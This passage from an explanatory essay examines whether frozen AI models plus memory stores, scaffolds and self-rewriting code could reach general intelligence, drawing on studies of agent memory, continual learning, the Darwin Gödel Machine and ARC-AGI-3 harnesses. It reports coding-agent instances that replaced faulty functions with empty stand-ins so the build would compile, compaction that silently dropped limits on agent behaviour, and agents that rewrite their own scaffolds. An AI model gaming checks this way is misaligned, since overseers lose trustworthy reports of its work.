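The first round is more informative about general learning. Near the end of that round, an agent with memory already had rules from most of the other requests, yet agents with memory did about as well in the round as those without. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the requests had little in common, so each depended on its own rule. The experiment shows that agents can remember how to handle recurring cases, but gives little evidence that they became better at banking in general. The researchers did not test unseen types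 of request, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

Even direct correction had limited success. After up to three chances to see the right actions, Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 requests in round 4. The limit of one rule per conversation may explain some of these failures. Models also struggle to apply information they already have. In earlier tests on this benchmark, even the best models solved only about 40% of requests when the prompt contained exactly the documents they needed.

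### When remembering does harm

*Memory as Belief* (2026) compared several memory methods on five benchmarks, using two models whose weights stayed fixed. Some methods did worse than the same model with no memory. The paper suggests that searching by similarity of meaning can return notes that look related but help little. Its method, BEAM, estimates how much a memory will help with the current task and corrects that estimate with experience. BEAM had the best average score with both models, ahead of the strongest competing method by 3.9 and 2.4 percentage points.

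This problem is called "memory-induced degradation". *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes reducing it by linking memories to evidence. In the editing job, a rule about humour might be linked to the clip the host rejected, so that an instance could check whether the rule fits a new guest.

Summaries cause a different kind of loss. When a session outgrows the context window, a scaffold can have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped restrictions on the agent's behaviour. They also cite research on how memory stores deteriorate as they grow, for example because similar entries interfere with each other or because a fact changes but the entries that depend on it are not updated. If the host changed his mind about clip length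 in month four, a dozen older notes might still give the old limit.

### The objection from continual learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Patel thinks it is a huge problem that today's models lack this ability, and he doubts that written notes can replace it. He asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. No student would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became.

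The analogy is strongest for physical skills that depend on breath and fingers. But Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do language tasks for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things for themselves. He also found that the coding tool Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary made during compaction left out the reason for it.

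His experience of writing essays with a model supports the use of notes more than he suggests. The model's first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote one himself, it began to make good suggestions for the next. It had learned something about his style from an example, without any change to its weights, and lost it when the session ended. A scaffold could save the rewritten paragraphs themselves and put them into the next session. This might not keep working over hundreds of essays, since the scaffold would have to choose which paragraphs to show.

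Patel expected that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher whom Patel had interviewed, thought that white-collar jobs would be automated within five years even if progress stopped, because it is easy enough to collect data on them. Bricken's forecast gives little support to premise 6, because using such data would normally mean training on it. In an essay reproduced as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel later argued that if models could soon learn on the job by themselves, companies would not need to train so many specific skills into them beforehand, and that if they couldn't, AGI was not imminent.

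In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger thezvi replies that once "I figure out how to make AI do something, that's it, it's done". This is true of a good prompt or a stored program, which every later instance can use. But he is describing a method that a person figures out, and premise 6 requires the system to figure it out itself.

### Whether text can teach a new concept

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) makes the stronger objection that real understanding "has to be in the weights, not the context window". He accepts that a model with an external memory can imitate any computer, as Schuurmans showed, but points out that it could do so without understanding the computation.

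Byrnes gives the example of a model trained on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and nothing that depends on it. If a developer then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window, Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that went beyond the books.

His reason is that a language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A student has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before more advanced ideas. If none of this is in the weights, the model has to work through all of these ideas, in order, in the layers available for one token. It starts the next token with the same weights, so the textbook is as unintelligible as before. A human student also starts out confused, but her brain changes as she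 studies, so after a few weeks she can understand the same page.

A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that written reasoning removes the limit on the number of steps. The model can work something out in its upper layers, write the conclusion down, and read it back in its lower layers when it produces the next token. The commenter argued that a good explanation of a matrix would leave useful numbers in the KV cache, which could serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's own notes only make the textbook longer. He thinks no text, however long, could explain the advanced ideas to a model that has to understand them within one pass through its layers.

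The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought that later ones might learn to write explanations especially suited to themselves. That would take more training. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposed rewarding models for writing and using memories well, which would also take more training and which its author had not yet tried. A builder limited to frozen models could try many explanations and keep those that led to correct answers, but could not train the model to understand them.

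Byrnes supports his theory by noting that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models tend to do worse in unusual private codebases, where many unfamiliar parts depend on each other. Both observations fit his theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models have had less practice with such material. His argument about layers is more specific, but it does not establish how much a model can do with a concept it only partly understands.

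Another commenter offered a counterexample, a network trained on records of a second program learning to play games. The network then seemed to learn by itself without changing its weights. Byrnes compared this to a person who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game and then wins in two. The person may have learned the friend's winning strategy without becoming a better learner. To show that it had learned more than a strategy, the network would have to play better than the best play in its training records. The commenter had thought a graph showed this, but he conceded that he had misread it.

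Many jobs might not require learning at this depth. The first commenter argued that models already know enough to automate AI research without learning a whole new field. That may be right for research that applies existing ideas. But Byrnes's test only requires learning an established branch of mathematics, not inventing one, and a well-educated adult can do that learning from books and practice. A system that failed the test would lack something important under most definitions of AGI.

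Supporters of premise 6 can also point to human organisations. A hospital may replace its entire staff over 40 years and still treat patients better than before, partly because it has written down its procedures and past mistakes. In Tablan and colleagues' transfer experiment, one model benefited from another's rules in a similar way, on a small scale. But new doctors also spend years practising beside experienced ones, and the written procedures work because their readers keep learning. Byrnes remarks that owning a library of unread mathematics textbooks doesn't make anyone a mathematician.

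Some recent methods are hard to classify as either taking notes or changing the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that continual learning by changing the weights may be closer than most people assume. One commenter on Byrnes's post mentioned a method from Sakana AI in which a trained network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for a language model. The original weights stay frozen and no further training run is needed, so a regulator who banned training would have to decide whether this counted as training. Byrnes does not regard such methods as real continual learning.

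### An experiment to separate the two views

According to Byrnes, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. A failure would be hard to interpret. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra would also remove much of physics, statistics and computer science, so the model might fail because it was worse at mathematics in general. The experiment also requires a new pretraining run.

Researchers could instead invent a subject and teach it to an existing model. Mathematicians would write a textbook with perhaps 30 new concepts, each defined in terms of earlier ones, and make sure none was a familiar idea under a new name. One copy of the model would get only the textbook. Another would also get a store of notes, a skill library and several weeks of computing time to work through exercises. Researchers would fine-tune a third copy on the textbook and the exercises, and a group of students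 would study the same material. The test would contain only new problems, sorted by how many layers of concepts each required.

If Byrnes is right, the copy with notes should do well on problems that need one or two new concepts and fail on deeper problems, however much time it has. If its scores on the deeper problems keep rising as it studies, his claim about the context window is wrong, or at least much too strong. If the fine-tuned copy succeeds where the copy with notes fails, changing the weights probably made the difference. If both copies fail and the students succeed, current training methods cannot teach the subject from so little material either.

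Tacit skill needs a longer test, because a preference nobody can put into words won't appear in a textbook. The host could rate clips from the AI editor and a newly hired human without knowing who made them. The clips would have to come from new episodes, since the bank experiment showed how easily gains on repeated cases can be mistaken for general improvement. Researchers could also compare the AI editor with a second one whose memory they erased every week, to measure how much of any gain came from experience.

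Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, has called for benchmarks that measure how much agents learn instead of how much they can already do. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to test learning over a short period, but six months of work would test whether the memory stores remain useful as they grow. If Patel is right, the AI editor would improve for a few weeks, while it collected the preferences that the host could explain, and then fall behind the human.

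## Modules that write code, including the system's own

Unlike notes, examples or standing instructions, a program in a skill library can do its job without a model rereading it. Premise 7 extends this idea from single skills to the whole system. The system's modules would write the tools it lacks and improve the scaffold that connects them, so people would no longer have to foresee and build every part.

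### One program instead of a million answers

MAKER, the system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, needed over three million model calls because it requested every move separately and took votes on the answers. A single call could request a program instead. In Python, a common programming language, six lines are enough:

```
def move(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
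        print(start, "to", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
move(20, "A", "C", "B")
```

To move a stack, the program first moves everything except the largest disk to the spare peg. It then moves the largest disk to the goal and the rest of the stack on top of it. It moves each smaller stack the same way until nothing is left to move. An ordinary laptop can list all 1,048,575 moves within seconds.

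The model has to write only one correct program, and the scaffold can test it before using it. Suppose a model writes a correct program only half the time. The scaffold runs each attempt with three disks, checks the seven moves against the rules, and requests a new program if anything is wrong. It needs two attempts on average. A model that chose each move itself and was right only half the time would have no realistic chance of finishing the puzzle, and voting among several answers for each move would not help if the wrong answers agreed.

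Other instances can use the finished program as a module without reading its code. If it has a bug, the same input normally produces the same mistake, which makes the bug easier to find than a model's occasional error.

This only works for jobs that somebody can reduce to exact rules. A program that finds the funniest moment in a podcast would have to call a model, and its choice would be no better than the model's judgement. Most scaffolds mix exact code with model calls. Rewriting a scaffold can give a model better tools and more chances to check its work, but some of the judgement still has to come from the model.

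### Searching for better programs

A model can reproduce the well-known solution to the Tower of Hanoi. For an unsolved problem, a system can generate many candidate programs and build on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this with Gemini models.

A user of AlphaEvolve describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically also supplies an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly sends some of the better programs to a model, which proposes changes. The evaluator scores the new versions, and a database stores them for later rounds.

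AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the four-by-four case in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve turned a skeleton program into a search procedure, in one case through 15 rounds of changes, and that procedure found the multiplication methods.

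In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind reports testing the system of the same name on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and it made one widely used component of language models up to 32.5% faster. Such efficiency gains would still help after frontier training stopped, because they let the same chips run more instances.

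The announcement does not give the cost of a run. According to the announcement, most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. However, in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and adjusting what the system should aim for.

The method works without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that uses models anyone can download and that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. But solving one problem usually doesn't make the system better at the next. To improve at everything it does, the system would have to change its own scaffold.

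### A scaffold that rewrites itself

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, including prompts, memory, tools and control logic. With a frozen model, θ never changes, and the agent improves by replacing Σ₀ with Σ₁, then Σ₂, and so on. Since Σ is ordinary source code, an agent that can write code can edit it.

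It is hard to tell whether an edit to a system's own code is an improvement. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, because an extra tool may help one model and hinder another. Their system tests each change instead.

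It starts with one simple coding agent, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's test logs go to a model, which proposes a new feature. The parent then adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
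3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
4. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping weak agents can help later, since the best agent's ancestors include two that scored below their own parents. Over 80 rounds, the system developed tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages, whereas the first agent could only handle whole files. It also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, so part of the gain came from extra inference compute.

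Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
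| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements transferred to other models, though the gain was four times as large with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with o3-mini. The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one developed on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of general skill. That is fair for some of the changes, such as better editing tools, but both benchmarks test programming.

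A score can also rise because the agent happens to suit the tasks used to select it. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both.

The starting agent was deliberately simple, which left plenty of room for improvement. On SWE-bench, the best agent the system produced was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked, but worse than the best proprietary ones. On Polyglot, it did far better than Aider, a coding agent that people had been improving for over a year. So the system automated much of the work of designing a scaffold, but it didn't surpass the best human designs on SWE-bench, the harder benchmark.

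One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which compares it with a version whose agents share experience, estimates that a full run of either method with newer Claude models costs $13,000 on SWE-bench, or $1,500 on Polyglot. Most of the cost comes from testing the agents.

### Whether the gains level off

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents' growing skill helped them improve further. In one comparison, only the original simple agent made changes, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The full system kept improving for longer, which supports the idea that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. It is unknown whether the system would have kept improving past 80 rounds.

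This link exists because both the test and the self-modification are programming tasks. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code. In the original design, people wrote the procedure for choosing what to change, and the agents could not alter it. *Hyperagents* (2026) tries to extend the method to other fields by making that procedure editable too.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the results of related systems. SICA, an agent that edits its own code, rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, reached 56.7% on 60 tasks. Another system, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reached 78.3% on 60 tasks. The differences between these scores may partly reflect the different models the systems used, since the ceiling for coding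 agents rises as models improve, as *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out. Gains from better models would end if frontier training stopped.

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) proposes that the ceiling arises because an agent with a fixed set of possible changes gains less from each round of revision. The agent can avoid these diminishing returns for a while by rewriting its scaffold, since new tools make new changes possible. With a frozen model, the agent still reaches a ceiling eventually, but its gains before then may come in jumps. He has proposed an experiment to test this but has not run it.

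He measured how often 30 agents from one model family failed on the same tasks. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the agents failed, and on at least one task they all did. On a public coding benchmark, each extra round of revision improved results less than the one before, though the remaining tasks were fewer and harder.

The history of the best agent in *Group-Evolving Agents* fits this pattern. A change to its testing logic added 0.22 to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three successive revisions of its editing tools added 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02. One agent's history is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect once a scaffold already has the obvious tools.

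### Half a million lines in eleven days

The tasks in these benchmarks are small compared with the software a general system might need to write for itself. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports a much larger job. He created Bun, a program that runs code in the web language JavaScript. It consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Many of these mistakes are impossible in the safe part of another language, Rust, because its compiler rejects them. (A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run.)

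Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate each pattern from Zig to Rust, had it write a guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. In about 50 automated workflows, one instance of the model typically wrote or fixed code, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first instance's reasoning. Up to 64 instances worked at once.

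None of the code worked at first. Once the files were in place, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The scaffold divided these among the instances to fix, then did the same with the failing tests. After 11 days, the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms. The model calls would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

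He supervised for most of the 11 days. When a problem recurred, he had the model change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for example, instances of the model sharing a folder kept undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Unlike most new projects, this one had a working program to copy and a test suite with over a million checks. Even so, 19 known faults got through. One came from a line of code that had the same form in both languages but that the Rust compiler left out of the released program.

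Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude, so he has an interest in the story. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, provides some outside confirmation that the result is in use. He found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Claude Code is a scaffold that runs on Bun, so instances of Claude had rewritten part of the software that runs Claude. The rewrite made Claude Code start about 10% faster on Linux, but it did not make the model better at any task. A system could rewrite much of its own code this way without becoming more intelligent.

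### A compiler from scratch

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. There was no coordinator. Each instance ran in a loop, claiming a task by creating a small file, doing the work and then choosing another task. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code, could compile Linux and passed 99% of most test suites.

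Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the working environment. He writes that the checker must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the instances solve the wrong problem. When the instances tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. He solved this with a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new one. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different instances could work on different bugs.

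Progress stalled near the end as new features kept breaking old ones. The instances could not make the compiler's output compact enough for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage. The code it produces also runs slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could pass large test suites but could not compile any large project.

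Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, reviewed the code. Willison quotes him as saying it resembled "a competent textbook implementation", the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce. That is impressive for two weeks of unattended work, but people have known how to write a C compiler for decades, and many have published their code and tests.

### Research without a test suite

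A system that has to extend itself will also face questions that have no existing tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has received data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

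The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck at this stage. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the researchers had first tried, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. One grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Each agent used less than half of its budget for model calls.

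Both agents could request reviews from other instances, and in about fifteen rounds no review recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again with a new plan, although each could launch a fresh instance with no record of the failed attempt.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and some of the study's leaders already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. A second test, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold, had similar results on one of the questions. This agent used real data, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. However, it used its whole budget in just over two days and left little of it for writing.

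The most direct evidence on premise 7 comes from the preparations for the study by Kirgis and colleagues. After some pilot runs, they gave the logs to Claude Fable 5 and had it rewrite the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. The same model had ported Bun three months before the study came out. During the port it could compile and test each change, whereas testing a new research scaffold takes days and an expert's opinion.

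### Where the scores come from

The successful projects all had a reliable automatic way to tell better work from worse, and people had supplied most of it.

| Project | What judged the work | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | An evaluator program | Usually the user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Programming tasks with tests | The makers of the benchmarks |
| Bun in Rust | The compiler and over a million checks | Rust's and Bun's developers |
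| C compiler | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Other programmers, with additions by Carlini |
| AI research papers | Reviews by language models | AI reviewing tools of unknown reliability |

A high score has to be hard to get by accident or by a shortcut. When the goal was to make all of Bun compile, some instances replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled. Sumner added a rule that reviewers must reject such workarounds. Without a person watching, a system might have kept the empty functions until a later test failed.

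A separate safeguard is to hold back some tasks for a final test, so that an agent can't tailor its scaffold to them. This still requires a task with known answers. The coding agent in *Meta-Harness* (2026), which writes scaffolds for another model, can read the code and logs of all earlier attempts but never sees results from the final test. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that on a text-classification task, the agent's best scaffold did better than ACE, the system that built playbooks from experience, and used less context.

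A system might instead develop its own evaluators. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), agents and their evaluators evolve together. One run on paper writing produces a writer, a reviewer and a second reviewer that looks for weaknesses. This could help where no fixed test exists, but someone still has to check whether the evolved reviewers recognise good papers. In the main experiments, GPT-5.5 ran the agents and also served on the panels that scored them, so a paper could score well because the writer and the panel shared a weakness.

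The AI reviews in the research study look more promising, since they found real faults. Kirgis and colleagues think such reviews might drive quick progress if they proved reliable. The researchers could not establish that reliability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. The AI reviews were also milder than the human graders' assessments.

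The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by testing 80 new agents on dozens of tasks each. Having 80 research scaffolds write one paper each, at the same $3,000 budget per paper, could cost $240,000 in model calls, and someone would have to judge all 80 papers. A large company could afford this, but one paper per scaffold is a very noisy test, so the company might select the luckiest scaffold.

Supporters of premise 7 can reasonably reply that much useful work has automatic tests, and that a system can write good tests itself. Models do write tests for their own programs, but a model that has misunderstood a task may write a test with the same misunderstanding. Self-extension is therefore most credible for tools with a clear specification, such as a faster search program. It is much less established for modules that have to decide what is worth doing.

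### Writing the code that trains a model

A system that can write any program can write a training program, and agents already do this on a small scale. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents improved the training of small language models, in some cases beating human experts. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. AlphaEvolve cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the family of models it runs on.

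Zhang and colleagues expect later versions of their machine to rewrite their own training scripts, because the frozen model limits what the current version can do. In the notation above, such a system would change θ as well as Σ. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* describes a small version of this, in which a model with 8 billion weights learns to edit its scaffold while training adjusts its weights. On the classification task, this model did about as well as Meta-Harness, which needs a separate frontier model to propose the changes.

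Any of this would break a ban on all training, so it falls outside the argument about frozen models. But agents could legally do much of it under a cap on the size of training runs or a ban on pretraining alone.

It is uncertain how far agents could take this work without people. The small training experiments have clear scores, such as the time needed to reach a given accuracy, and each attempt takes little compute. Choosing what to try in a very large run takes more judgement, and judgement is where the research agents failed. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much of it consists of improving scores that a program can measure.

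AlphaEvolve's search for ways to multiply matrices would be a hard case for a regulator trying to define training. The search adjusts numbers step by step to reduce a measured error, as a training program does, but it produces a multiplication method rather than a model.

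## How much structure has added to unchanged models

The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled a coding agent's score without changing the model inside it. Premise 8 is that all such gains together are large enough to reach AGI.

Getting more ability out of an existing model is called elicitation. It includes better prompts, scaffolds, tools and extra inference compute, and many researchers also count light further training. Some of the best-known gains depend on that training, so they would not be available under a ban on all training.

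### Converting gains into training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten on a trivia test, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique lets a model trained with *C* operations reach a score that would otherwise take *C*′ operations of training, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

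One example is PaLM, a family of Google models. On two sets of mathematics problems, prompting the version with 62 billion weights to reason step by step helped more than switching to the version with 540 billion. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train, which puts the gain from prompting at about 9.

Most of the techniques reviewed in "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" improved performance more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20-fold increase would. But many of them, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, needed fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Putting worked examples in the prompt doesn't change the weights, and it matched about a 2-fold increase in training compute on two benchmarks and more than a 26-fold increase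 on another. With LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions, GPT-3.5 outperformed an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on short programming tasks. GPT-4 probably took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the improvement matched more than a 10-fold increase, although LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute.

Davidson and colleagues took all their data from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. One of their formulas gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, which they considered implausible. A very high figure can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. The measure does not work for many agents, because a bare model cannot browse the web or run a program no matter how much it is trained.

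Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* made a similar estimate in 2025, putting the gain from reasoning models at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's models, roughly half of the gain came from the special training and half from longer thinking. About a tenth of the benchmarks examined showed practically no improvement.

In these units, premise 8 requires that the compute used to train the best frozen model, multiplied by the combined gain from everything built around it, reach the compute that would produce AGI by training alone. Nobody knows how much compute that is, and there may be no such amount, because training of the present kind may never produce AGI. The combined gain is uncertain too. Davidson and colleagues suspected that techniques aimed at the same task have diminishing returns, so that two tenfold gains would multiply a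 model's effective training compute by much less than 100.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

Comparing one model in different scaffolds avoids the conversion. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A player's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, in two scaffolds.

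In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra chose which notes to carry forward as it played. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction to summarise long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
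| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The often-quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the difference is 36 points. The better results also cost less, so extra spending can't explain them.

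This is a very large effect for a change in how the software handles memory, but it may not be a gain from structure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both keep that reasoning. The Standard harness therefore measures these models in unusual conditions, and most of the adapter's advantage comes from removing a handicap. A team that builds on the products as sold already has this gain and cannot add it again.

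ARC Prize defended the standard setup because using the same conditions for everyone keeps comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol.

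With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks. ARC Prize also said at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too.

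### From 13% to 98% with one model

There is a longer series of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol, all on the 25 games that anyone can play online. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran the model inside Codex, where it could write programs, save files and view images of the game. These scores are for maximum reasoning effort.

| What surrounded GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested by | Score |
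|---|---|---|
| Official harness | OpenAI | 13.3% |
| The same, with reasoning kept and compaction | OpenAI | 38.3% |
| A general coding agent | Rodionov | 89.6% |
| The same, with an instruction to stop and report difficulties | Rodionov | 91.0% |
| The same, with a script that restarts lost games | Rodionov | 93.3% |
| A scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 | Rodionov | 97.9% |

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. The largest increase, from 38.3% to 89.6%, compares results from two research teams, so other differences in setup may have contributed. Still, a model that seemed far below human level in the official harness did much better than the average tester once it could write code.

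The specialised scaffold gives the model no extra facts about the games. It sorts records by level and attempt, restarts lost games, and requires the model to keep a written account of how each game works. The general agent could have done all of this, but only on its own initiative. Rodionov found that even a single instruction made a difference. When the agent stopped to report a problem, a script reminded it of the goal and told it to continue, without any person reading the report.

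That instruction raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and effort setting, and usually helped in a separate set of mazes. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Rodionov developed the instruction while working on ARC-AGI-3, and the specialised scaffold also came from his earlier studies of that benchmark. The last few steps in the table therefore draw on his knowledge of the test.

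### Where a better scaffold adds little

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA consists of general assistant tasks that require browsing the web and reading files. The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The second had the model write a plan and then carry it out, and the third had a planner, an actor and a rater.

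On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, or by 14 points if those runs count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. Some of the 28 points may come from the tools, because ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which leaves more room for a planner to improve accuracy.

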